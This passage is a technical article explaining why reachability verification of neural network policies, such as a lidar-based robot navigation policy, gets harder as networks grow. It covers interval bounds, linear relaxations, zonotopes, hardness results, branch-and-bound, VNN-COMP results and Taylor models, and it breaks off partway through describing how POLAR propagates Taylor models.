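# Why reachability verification of neural networks becomes harder as networks grow, and what this means for robot navigation policies

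## Bounding what a policy network can output

Reachability verification proves properties of every output a neural network can give for a set of inputs, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. In robotics, the network is usually a policy network, which maps a robot's observations to an action such as a speed and a turning rate. Observations are never exact. A laser range-finder may report 2.00 metres to a wall that is 1.99 metres away, and the network might have given a different steering command for the true distance. A verifier (the program that carries out the proof) therefore starts from all the observations within an assumed error bound of a given reading and computes a set that is certain to contain every action the network would give for any of them. If every action in that set is acceptable, the network's action is acceptable for any sensor error within the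 bound.

The method works well on small networks, but on larger ones the computation takes longer and the resulting set may grow to include both harmless and dangerous actions, which makes the verification inconclusive. Both problems appear even with the simplest kind of bound, on networks small enough to check by hand.

### The network and the question

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the input as z₀ = x and the i-th layer as

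zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The matrix Wᵢ holds the weights, the vector bᵢ holds the biases, and σᵢ is the activation function, which is nonlinear and usually acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each entry of zᵢ is the output of one neuron. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and the network's depth is its number of layers.

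For a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5, inputs of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification then treats them as fixed.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a wheeled robot. The network takes 25 observations, most of them distances from a lidar (a laser range-finder), plus one input that tracks a safety budget. It outputs forward speed and turning rate. They chose a hidden dimension of only 26 so that their verification tool could handle the network, and they examined what it outputs when the observations are wrong by up to ε = 0.01.

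Let 𝒳 be the box of all inputs whose entries each lie within ±ε of the reading. An entry that is known exactly, like the safety budget, gets a range of zero width. The reachable set ℛ is the set of all outputs f(x) for x in 𝒳. Let 𝒴 be the set of outputs that the designer considers acceptable. The safety property holds if ℛ lies entirely inside 𝒴. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) instead uses 𝒴 for the unsafe outputs, so in that notation the property holds if ℛ and 𝒴 do not overlap.

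Finding ℛ exactly often takes too much computation, so most verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain ℛ but may be larger. If this set fits inside 𝒴, then so does ℛ, and the proof is complete. If it doesn't fit, either the network can give a bad output, or no input produces the outputs that lie outside 𝒴 and they are in the set only because it is larger than ℛ.

Running the network on many perturbed readings does not guarantee finding the worst output, because the box contains infinitely many points. Testing only the corners is also impractical, since 25 uncertain observations give 2²⁵ of them, about 33.5 million, and the worst output need not be at a corner. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] has its lowest value in the middle. A more directed search helps but can still miss the worst output. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for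 Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small network classifies an image of a handwritten eight. The search used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. After 200 steps from each of ten random starts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same perturbation limit that the network classified as a two.

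Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this kind of search falsification and distinguish it from verification. Any fault the search finds is real, but failing to find one establishes very little.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe case safe. Soundness is indispensable but easy to achieve on its own, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. Liu and colleagues also require that any violation a complete verifier reports be real. All the methods in their survey are sound, but several give up completeness for speed. They lose it by over-approximating the reachable set, because a set that is too large can extend outside 𝒴 when the true reachable set does not.

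### Interval arithmetic and the dependency it loses

The simplest over-approximation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the calculation. Interval arithmetic supplies the rules for carrying such limits along. Kearfott, in *Interval Computations*, dates its modern development from R. E. Moore's dissertation and gives the rules as follows:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
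- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- [a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain zero

Each rule gives the exact range for a single operation. A program must also round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that rounding errors cannot leave the true value outside the computed range.

Bounding a neural network's output takes very little interval arithmetic. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its midpoint and its radius (half its width). At each layer, the program multiplies the midpoint by the weights and adds the biases, as it would for an ordinary input. It multiplies the radius by the absolute values of the weights and ignores the biases. Because ReLU never decreases, the program can apply it directly to both ends of the resulting interval.

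For the neuron above, suppose both inputs may be off by 0.1. The midpoint before ReLU is −0.5 and the radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, which gives the interval [−0.8, −0.2], so the output after ReLU is 0. If both inputs may be off by 0.2, the interval becomes [−1.1, 0.1] and the output lies between 0 and 0.1. Computing these intervals for a whole network takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

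So far nothing has gone wrong. The exactness ends when the same quantity enters a calculation more than once. Consider a tiny network that feeds x into two identical neurons and subtracts one from the other:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x in [0, 1].

The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for each neuron, and the subtraction rule then gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. An output of 1 would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x = 0 in the second, which is impossible because both receive the same x. Interval arithmetic misses this because it keeps only each neuron's range. This is called the dependency problem, and it occurs throughout a policy network because every neuron in the first hidden layer draws on the same observations.

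*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft whose network must output a steering angle no greater than 20. The network has two inputs, the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic bounds the first neuron to [11, 27] and the second to [5, 11], so it bounds the output to [0, 22], which exceeds the limit. But the network cannot output 22, because that would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron and x = 4 and y = 1 in the second at the same time.

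Their remedy is to keep formulas for as long as possible. Both neurons are positive throughout the box, so ReLU changes nothing, and (2x + 3y) − (x + y) simplifies to x + 2y. Its range is [6, 16], which is below 20. When a neuron's input can be either negative or positive, ReLU is not linear over the box, so their program uses numeric bounds at that neuron instead. Taylor models extend the idea by replacing the linear formula with a polynomial plus an error interval. Intervals also lose the shape of a set. An upright box around a tilted set includes corners that lie outside the set, which is called the wrapping effect.

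### Running time, looseness and a settled answer

"Hard to verify" can mean three things, and people often don't specify which. The computation may take too long, the set it returns may be much larger than the true one (a "loose" set), or the result may not settle whether the property holds. One of these problems can occur without the others, as the small aircraft example shows. The limits of 25 and 15 below are additions to the original example.

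| Calculation | Output range | Proves "at most 25"? | Proves "at most 20"? | Proves "at most 15"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [0, 22] | yes | no | no |
| Plain intervals, angle range cut in half | [2, 20] | yes | yes | no |
| Formulas kept | [6, 16] | yes | yes | no |

Plain interval bounds are quick to compute but loose. They are tight enough to prove that the output stays within a limit of 25, but too loose to prove a limit of 20. No method can prove a limit of 15, because x = 6 and y = 5 produce 16. Whether a bound is tight enough therefore depends on the margin the designer has left.

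Looseness is also hard to measure. He and colleagues report that in simulation their computed action sets were on average 0.019 metres per second wide in forward speed and 0.087 radians per second wide in turning rate. Part of that width is the network's real response to sensor error and part may be looseness, but the total doesn't show how much is which. Sampling can limit the uncertainty. The spread of actions over a few thousand perturbed readings can never exceed the true width, and the verifier's figure can never fall below it, so the looseness is at most the difference between the two.

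The second row of the table shows how loose bounds increase running time. When the first answer is inconclusive, the verifier can divide the input set into smaller pieces and bound each separately, which is called input splitting. With the angle split at 3, the two halves give [2, 16] and [6, 20], which together prove the limit of 20. The bounds tighten because narrower intervals leave less room for contradictory combinations. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any network with finitely many layers, a finite number of splits can make the excess arbitrarily small.

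The number of pieces needed is finite but can be very large. In the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which has one input, cutting [0, 1] into k equal pieces gives the range [−1/k, 1/k], so it takes 10 pieces to show that the output stays within 0.1 of zero and 100 to show that it stays within 0.01. With 25 observations, halving the range of each one once produces about 33.5 million boxes. Checking them all at 2.5 seconds per box, the average time He and colleagues needed for one robot state, would take more than two and a half years for a single reading.

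A sensible verifier chooses which input range to split, and Wang and colleagues pick the input with the most influence on the output. This choice matters even in their toy example, where halving the distance range instead of the angle range gives an output range of [1, 21], which does not settle whether the property holds. Still, Marzari and colleagues note that the number of verification calls grows exponentially in the worst case.

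The time for a proof is roughly the number of boxes multiplied by the time per box, so the time for one pass reveals little about the total. A larger network increases the time per box because there are more weights to multiply. It can also increase the number of boxes, because looser bounds call for more of them. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that plain interval bounds can fail by being too loose, "especially for very deep networks", even though each pass still takes little computation. Many fast passes can still take less time overall than a few slow steps. Wang and colleagues' program proved one property within 4 hours that Reluplex, a solver that reasons about each ReLU exactly, had not settled after 5 days. Those are 2018 results on small networks, but the trade-off between a few slow steps and many fast ones remains.

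### One decision or a whole journey

The verification described so far concerns a single decision, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and can choose forward, left or right. The network scores each action, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. The property to verify is that "forward" never scores highest for any lidar reading within the error bound.

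Dependency matters here too, because all three scores come from the same last hidden layer. Bounding them separately and then comparing the ranges discards the information they share. Gowal and colleagues, who work on image classifiers, keep some of this information by folding the comparison into the final layer and bounding the difference between two scores directly.

A proof of this kind does not show that the robot will reach its goal without a collision. That requires the verifier to follow the closed loop, in which the action moves the robot, the new position changes the next observation, and the network acts again. The verifier must now prove that no path from any permitted starting state ever enters a collision state, which takes a model of how the robot moves as well as the network's weights. Marzari and colleagues call this multi-step verification, and they point out that a policy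 can be robust at every step and still fail over a long run as small errors add up. The verifier's over-approximation can also accumulate, because the enclosure at one step becomes the input set for the next.

The two kinds of result are easy to confuse when a paper describes a navigation policy as "verified". He and colleagues keep them separate. Their formal guarantee covers the set of actions at each state they examined. To check for collisions, they simulate the robot's motion for one control interval under each of nine actions from that set, and they state that this is a sampled test, not a proof of closed-loop safety.

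## Why exact and near-exact bounds become expensive in large networks

A ReLU neuron either outputs its input unchanged ("on") or outputs zero ("off"). Fixing every neuron as on or off would reduce the whole network to one linear formula. Finding the largest value of that formula is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables. Exact verification is slow because a box of inputs usually allows many combinations of on and off neurons, and the worst output could occur under any of them.

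### Two cases for every unstable neuron

For many neurons, the verifier has only one case to consider. The earlier neuron with weights 2 and −1 always outputs 0 when both observations may be wrong by 0.1, so the verifier can replace it with zero. When they may be wrong by 0.2, the neuron is unstable, meaning its input can be negative or positive, and the verifier has to consider both cases. Two unstable neurons allow up to four combinations, and n of them allow up to 2ⁿ. That is up to 1,024 combinations for 10 unstable neurons, just over a million for 20, and more than 10¹⁵ for 50.

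Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, describe the usual way to give this problem to an existing solver. They write it as a mixed-integer linear program, which has ordinary variables plus one binary variable for each ReLU. For a neuron whose input s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output t and the binary variable a satisfy

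t ≥ 0, t ≥ s, t ≤ u·a, t ≤ s − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces t = 0, and setting a = 1 forces t = s. The solver fixes the binary variables one at a time and bounds what remains with a linear relaxation, which lets the unfixed variables take fractional values. This method is exact, but Entesari and Fazlyab note that general-purpose solvers can be slow because they ignore the layered structure of a network.

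### How many of the cases can occur

Many of the 2ⁿ on/off combinations of n unstable neurons never occur. For example, both neurons in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) are unstable when x ranges from −1 to 1, which gives four combinations, but only two occur when x is not 0. Only the first neuron is on when x is positive, and only the second is on when x is negative.

Each case that does occur corresponds to a linear region, a part of the input space on which the network follows one linear formula. With one input and one hidden layer, each neuron switches at a single point, so n neurons divide the input line into at most n + 1 regions. Twenty neurons give at most 21 regions, although they have over a million on-off combinations. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line, and 20 lines divide the plane into at most 211 regions. For d inputs, the number of regions grows no faster than nᵈ,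 which for a fixed d is far below 2ⁿ once n is large.

Further layers multiply the regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the bound for a network with ℓ layers, of which the last is the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. The number of linear regions is at most of order

n^((ℓ−1)d).

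With two inputs and 20 neurons per hidden layer, that is on the order of 400 regions for one hidden layer, 160,000 for two and 64 million for three. The three-layer network has 60 neurons, which gives 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations.

A small d helps a great deal, but robots with range-finders don't have a small d. The policy in He et al. has 25 uncertain observations and a hidden width of 26. Twenty-six neurons have 67,108,864 on-off combinations, and a single layer of them with 25 free inputs can realise all but one. Doubling the width to 52 raises the maximum number of combinations the layer can realise to about 2 × 10¹⁵, roughly 30 million times as many.

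### Why no algorithm is fast on every network

Going through all the regions is slow, and results from complexity theory make it unlikely that any method can skip most of that work for every network. The number of regions alone does not rule out such a method.

Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They did this by showing how to turn any instance of 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. 3-SAT is also NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and finding one would give fast algorithms for many other problems.

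A compact form of the idea appears in a test set by Edoardo Manino, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe. Each statement becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). One way to build the rest is the following:

- For the clause "A or not B or C", add a hidden neuron ReLU(b − a − c). If all inputs are 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when the clause fails (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 0 otherwise.
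- The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons. It reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
- For every input x, add two more hidden neurons and compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these terms, so it is 0 only if no input is fractional.

Some input produces y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when the clauses have a solution. With v statements and c clauses, the network has v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs, so it is not much larger than the problem it encodes. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

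NP-completeness also means that a violation is easy to confirm. Given a list of which neurons are on and which are off, a single linear program determines whether any input that produces this pattern violates the property. The hard part is finding the right list or showing that none exists. Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

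In the construction above, the number of inputs grows with the number of statements, so networks with few inputs might still be easy to verify. Froese and colleagues studied this possibility for one of the simplest verification questions, whether a network's output is ever positive. Going through all linear regions answers it in roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, where d is the number of inputs. An algorithm that took, say, 2ᵈ·n² steps would be far better, because the power of n would stay fixed as d grew. They prove that no such algorithm exists if the exponential time hypothesis holds, which is the widely held belief that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Under that hypothesis, the power of n must grow in proportion to d for any fixed number of layers from two upwards. The proof encodes the search for k mutually connected points in a graph into a network whose number of inputs is proportional to k.

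Depth is a separate source of hardness, because the same question remains NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers may grow. A small example shows how depth can complicate a function of one input. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 over the second half. Feeding its output into a copy of itself gives two peaks, and a third copy gives four. Ten copies in a row use only 20 neurons but give a graph with 1,024 straight pieces on that interval.

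Accepting a rough answer does not help in the worst case either. Froese and colleagues show that approximating a ReLU network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

### What the hardness results leave open for a trained network

All of these theorems concern the worst network of a given size, and training seldom produces networks that resemble 3-SAT puzzles. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions, each have 300 neurons in six layers, so in principle each has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations. When researchers first verified them, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification programs, three programs answered all 186 questions about the same networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question. Three programs also solved all 100 of Manino's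 3-SAT networks, which have up to 100 inputs, while two others solved 18 and 59.

The number of neurons that are unstable over the particular box matters more than the total number of neurons. It depends on the weights and the size of the sensor error, and it can differ widely between two networks of the same size, or even between two networks that compute the same function. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen used this to build a competition benchmark called ReluSplitter. Their program rewrites the network in a verification problem so that stable neurons become unstable while every output stays the same. On a set that mixed original and rewritten networks, the best verification program in 2025 solved 77.7% of the problems and the runner-up 35.0%, even though the rewritten networks had three times the usual time limit.

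An engineer therefore can't conclude from such a theorem that a given policy is infeasible to verify. The theorem is a reason not to expect one program to handle every policy, or to assume that success at one network size will carry over to a larger one. Training methods that keep neurons stable, covered in a later section, work by moving networks away from the hard cases.

### Intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes

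Instead of going through the cases separately, a verifier can enclose both at once. Three methods do this, each using more information than the one before. We can compare how much computation they need by counting the multiplications each method performs on a network with L layers of w neurons each.

Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and takes about twice as much computation as running the network. Running a network with L layers of width w takes w² multiplications per layer, so the total computation grows as L·w², and doubling the width quadruples it.

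Linear bounds keep two straight lines per neuron, one above the ReLU and one below it. The best-known versions are CROWN and DeepPoly. For an unstable neuron with input s between l and u, they use

α·s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The mixed-integer program gives the same line when a takes fractional values. The lower line passes through zero, and the verifier can choose its slope α.

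The calculation then runs backwards, starting with the output as a linear formula in the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, it replaces every neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and every neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It then multiplies by the weights to express the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs are left. The largest value of this formula over a box of inputs is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula larger.

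For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the linear upper bounds on the two terms are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. When they are added, x cancels and the bound is 1, which is the true maximum. Interval arithmetic gives 2 because it loses the dependency of both terms on the same x.

This accuracy requires a lot of computation. Before the verifier can draw the lines for a neuron, it needs that neuron's l and u, and the best way to get them is another backward calculation from that layer to the inputs. Carrying w neurons back through one layer means multiplying two w × w matrices, which takes about w³ multiplications. The second layer needs one such step, the third needs two, and so on, so the total for L layers is about L²·w³/2. Doubling the width multiplies this total by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four. A verifier can reduce the computation by taking l and u from interval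 arithmetic and going backwards only once, from the outputs, but the intervals are then wider and the lines less accurate.

Zonotopes carry the shared information forwards. A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of a common list of unknowns, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. The input x in [−1, 1] is simply ε₁. A layer's weights act on the centre and on the multiples, which involves no approximation. An unstable ReLU becomes

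λ·s + μ + μ·ε_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)).

This is a sloping band that contains the ReLU's graph, and the new unknown ε_new gives the position within the band. For s = ε₁, λ = ½ and μ = ¼, so ReLU(x) becomes ε₁/2 + ¼ + ε₂/4, and ReLU(−x) becomes −ε₁/2 + ¼ + ε₃/4. Their sum is ½ + (ε₂ + ε₃)/4, which lies between 0 and 1, again the exact range.

Every unstable neuron adds an unknown to the calculations for all later layers. If most neurons are unstable, layer k involves about k·w unknowns, and the total computation again grows as L²·w³. If few are unstable, the total stays much closer to the number of inputs times the computation needed for plain intervals.

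| Method | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | Cost grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range | [0, 1] | 0 | up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons |
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | L·w² |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | L²·w³ |
| Zonotopes | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | up to L²·w³ |

Both examples use x in [−1, 1].

### Why better slopes cannot close the gap

In the third column of the table, all three methods fail, although the network always outputs 0. Both neurons are unstable on [−1, 1], whereas on the earlier range of [0, 1] they are stable and keeping formulas gives exactly 0.

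Linear bounds give an upper bound of (x + 1)/2 − α·x. Its largest value is 1 when α is either 0 or 1. When α = ½, x cancels and the bound drops to 0.5, the lowest any slope can give. Verifiers such as α-CROWN search for good slopes automatically by gradient ascent, and here the search would end at ½.

Over the interval [−1, 1], the graph of ReLU is a line with one bend, and the smallest convex shape that contains it is a triangle. At x = 0, this triangle reaches from 0 to 0.5. A method that bounds each neuron separately therefore has to allow the first neuron to output 0.5 while the second outputs 0, a difference of 0.5, even though both output 0 in the real network. Because the triangle is already the smallest convex shape for one neuron, changing the shape for either neuron can't capture the fact that their outputs are always equal.

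Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They used an enormous amount of computation to find the best bounds that neuron-by-neuron relaxation can give for a range of image classifiers, and these were only slightly tighter than the bounds from faster methods.

Real layers contain many neurons that share inputs and are partly correlated, and each pair loses a little precision in the same way as the two identical neurons, which are an artificial case because they could be merged. The loss per neuron depends on how far its input range extends on both sides of zero. The triangle's height at s = 0 is −u·l/(u − l), which is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] but only 0.05 for [−0.1, 0.1]. These losses compound in a deep network, because loose bounds in one layer widen the input ranges of the next, and wider ranges make more neurons unstable and their triangles taller.

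Verifiers can get past the barrier by bounding several neurons together. Some add cutting planes, which are inequalities that link the outputs of different neurons. The inequality "first output minus second output is at most 0" would settle the example. Useful inequalities are hard to find because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the size of the layer. A layer of 26 neurons has 325 pairs, while a layer of 260 has 33,670, and each has even more groups of three.

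### Splitting, and the return of exponential cost

The other way past the barrier is branch-and-bound, which brings back case splitting but only where it is needed. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem that is quick to compute. If this bound proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It sets aside every part where the bound proves the property and splits the rest again.

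A verifier can split on a neuron by separately considering the cases where the neuron's input is positive and where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), no choice of slopes gives an exact bound without splitting, but one split does. Both neurons equal x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, so the bound is exactly 0 in both cases.

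Splitting on neurons always ends, because after enough splits no unstable neuron remains and the last step is a linear program. It can end very quickly if the bounds succeed early. Suppose a network has 40 unstable neurons but the bound is always good enough after ten splits. The verifier then handles 1,024 final parts instead of the roughly 10¹² possible combinations. If the bounds are looser and need 20 splits, there are 1,048,576 parts. Each extra level of splitting doubles the work.

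The verifier can instead split the input box. Entesari and Fazlyab do this for neural controllers, using DeepPoly to compute the bounds. Their program keeps a lower and an upper limit on the worst output for each sub-box, discards sub-boxes that cannot contain the worst case, and divides the others further. It stops when the two limits are within the user's chosen tolerance. The method suits the controllers they study, which act on only a few state variables. Halving every input once gives 4 pieces for 2 inputs and 33,554,432 for 25 observations. Halving all 25 a second time gives about 10¹⁵.

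Verification programs can split inputs, neurons or both, depending on the problem. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once. A lidar policy network with 25 inputs and a few dozen unstable neurons has too many of each to split them all, so whether verification succeeds depends on how many splits the bounds make unnecessary.

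Much current research tries to reduce the number of splits. A 2025 method from the α,β-CROWN team, whose verifier combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, removes already-proven portions of a part before splitting it further. The team reports that this cut the total running time by more than half on one family of control problems. Davis et al. (2026) study lookahead, in which the verifier tries out possible splits before committing to one. Adding lookahead to α,β-CROWN and another verifier, Marabou, made both consistently faster. But when every part has to be split again, halving the running time only makes up for one more level of splitting, and a moderately larger network can require that extra level.

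### Network sizes and solved shares in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP provides the broadest evidence of what these programs can do on real networks. Each team tunes its program in advance, and the organisers run all the programs on rented machines of equal cost. Programs earn 10 points for a correct proof or for finding a genuine violation, lose 150 for a wrong answer, and get nothing for "unknown".

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in July 2026, which had 13 programs and 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The time limits added up to 147.5 hours, an average of about two and a half minutes per question. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two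 months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second. It uses much the same methods: linear bounds with tuned slopes, zonotopes, mixed-integer programs and branch-and-bound.

One entry, SuperSimple, does no splitting. It searches for a violation with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN with fixed slopes and then with tuned ones. Konstantin Kaulen entered it to see how well basic methods perform, and it came ninth, ahead of four programs that are more elaborate or less finished.

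In the 2025 results, α,β-CROWN, one of the best methods, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, about 95%. That share overstates how well it handles larger networks, because 1,080 of the questions concern two tiny text classifiers, each with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it solved all of those. Of the 124 questions it did not solve, 123 come from three sets of image classifiers: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and one that the CORA team contributed.

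| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| safeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% |
| CORA (images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s on average (2026) | 85.0% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 64.5% |
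| ViT (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62.5% |
| VGGNet-16 (images) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min on average (2026) | 100% |

The outcome depends on more than network size. VGGNet-16 has around 2,000 times as many parameters as the ViT networks, yet α,β-CROWN solved every question about it, partly because some of those questions let only a single pixel vary, which leaves nearly all neurons stable. The ViT networks are transformers, whose attention layers multiply quantities together and so contain nonlinear steps other than ReLU. For ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the benchmark organisers (the α,β-CROWN team itself) also removed the cases that a plain CROWN-style bound could already prove. The shares in the table for these benchmarks therefore cover only the harder cases and would be higher on an unfiltered sample.

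Some of the proofs claimed in these results are not valid. NNV, a program from Vanderbilt University, reported proofs for 190 of 200 properties on CIFAR-100, more than α,β-CROWN did. But α,β-CROWN found violations for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers contradict them. NNV includes a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains the difference. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains only false properties whose violations are hard to find. NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, still returned 12 proofs on its 50 questions, and CORA returned 18. Even when a method is sound, the program that implements it can have errors. Kaulen and colleagues' long-term goals for the competition include proofs that a separate program could check.

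The benchmarks closest to robotics are small. One of them, Cersyve, has networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that combine a controller, a model of the system's motion and a safety condition. They have two to six inputs, and the property must hold for every state in a bounded region, not just near one reading. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 questions, NeuralSAT solved 10 and PyRAT solved 8. By that measure, a policy of width 26 is well within the range of current programs for yes-or-no questions about a single decision.

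Splitting is harder to use in a closed loop because the enclosure at each step is the input set for the next. If the verifier cuts the first input set into 1,000 pieces to get a tight answer, it must either carry 1,000 sets into the next step, where each may need splitting again, or merge them into one larger set and lose much of the tightness it gained. Replacing straight lines with polynomials is meant to avoid this choice by keeping the enclosure tight with fewer pieces.

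## How a Taylor model passes through a network

A Taylor model encloses a function in a band around a polynomial. It is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval known as the remainder. The pair encloses a function f on a box D if

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

The order k is the highest total degree allowed in p. For example, the polynomial x − x³/3 with the remainder [−0.000191, 0.000191] is an order-3 Taylor model on [−0.2, 0.2] of tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. At x = 0.1 the polynomial equals 0.099667, so tanh(0.1) must lie within 0.000191 of that number. An ordinary interval is the special case in which p is a constant.

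*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) credits Taylor model arithmetic to Berz and Makino, who used it to compute guaranteed enclosures for the solutions of differential equations. Robot motion is usually modeled with differential equations too, so Taylor models can carry a set of states through both the network and the physics.

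### Adding and multiplying Taylor models

Suppose (p_f, I_f) encloses f and (p_g, I_g) encloses g on the same box. Their sum and product are

- f + g: (p_f + p_g, I_f + I_g)
- f · g: (p_f·p_g − r, I_f·B(p_g) + B(p_f)·I_g + I_f·I_g + B(r))

Here B(p) is any interval certain to contain the range of p on the box, and r collects the terms of p_f·p_g whose degree exceeds k. The first three parts of the product's remainder come from multiplying each function's error by the other's polynomial and the two errors by each other. The fourth part, B(r), accounts for truncation, which keeps the degree from growing with every multiplication by replacing the high-degree terms with an interval that contains their range.

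Multiplying the order-2 Taylor models f = 1 + x ± 0.01 and g = x − x² ± 0.02 on [−0.1, 0.1] gives the polynomial x − x³, plus error terms from the remainders. The −x³ term is above order 2, so it moves into the remainder as ±0.001. Since 1 + x lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x − x² lies in [−0.11, 0.1], f's remainder times g's polynomial adds at most 0.0011, g's remainder times f's polynomial adds at most 0.022, and the product of the two remainders adds at most 0.0002. The result is x ± 0.0243. About 90% of that error bound comes from g's remainder, which f's polynomial multiplies by up to 1.1.

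Like the formulas in the aircraft example, the polynomial preserves the link between each output and each input. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes range enclosures, such as boxes, from function enclosures. A range enclosure contains all the outputs that might occur, while a function enclosure also limits the outputs possible for each input.

### One layer at a time

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, describe a program that carries Taylor models through a network layer by layer. For a sensor reading sᵢ that may be wrong by up to ε, the starting Taylor model is

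sᵢ + ε·zᵢ, with zᵢ between −1 and 1 and a remainder of zero.

The lidar policy in He et al. would need 25 variables, z₁ to z₂₅, with ε = 0.01, while its safety budget would enter as a constant. POLAR also accepts inputs that already have higher-degree terms and a nonzero remainder. For each layer it then does the following:

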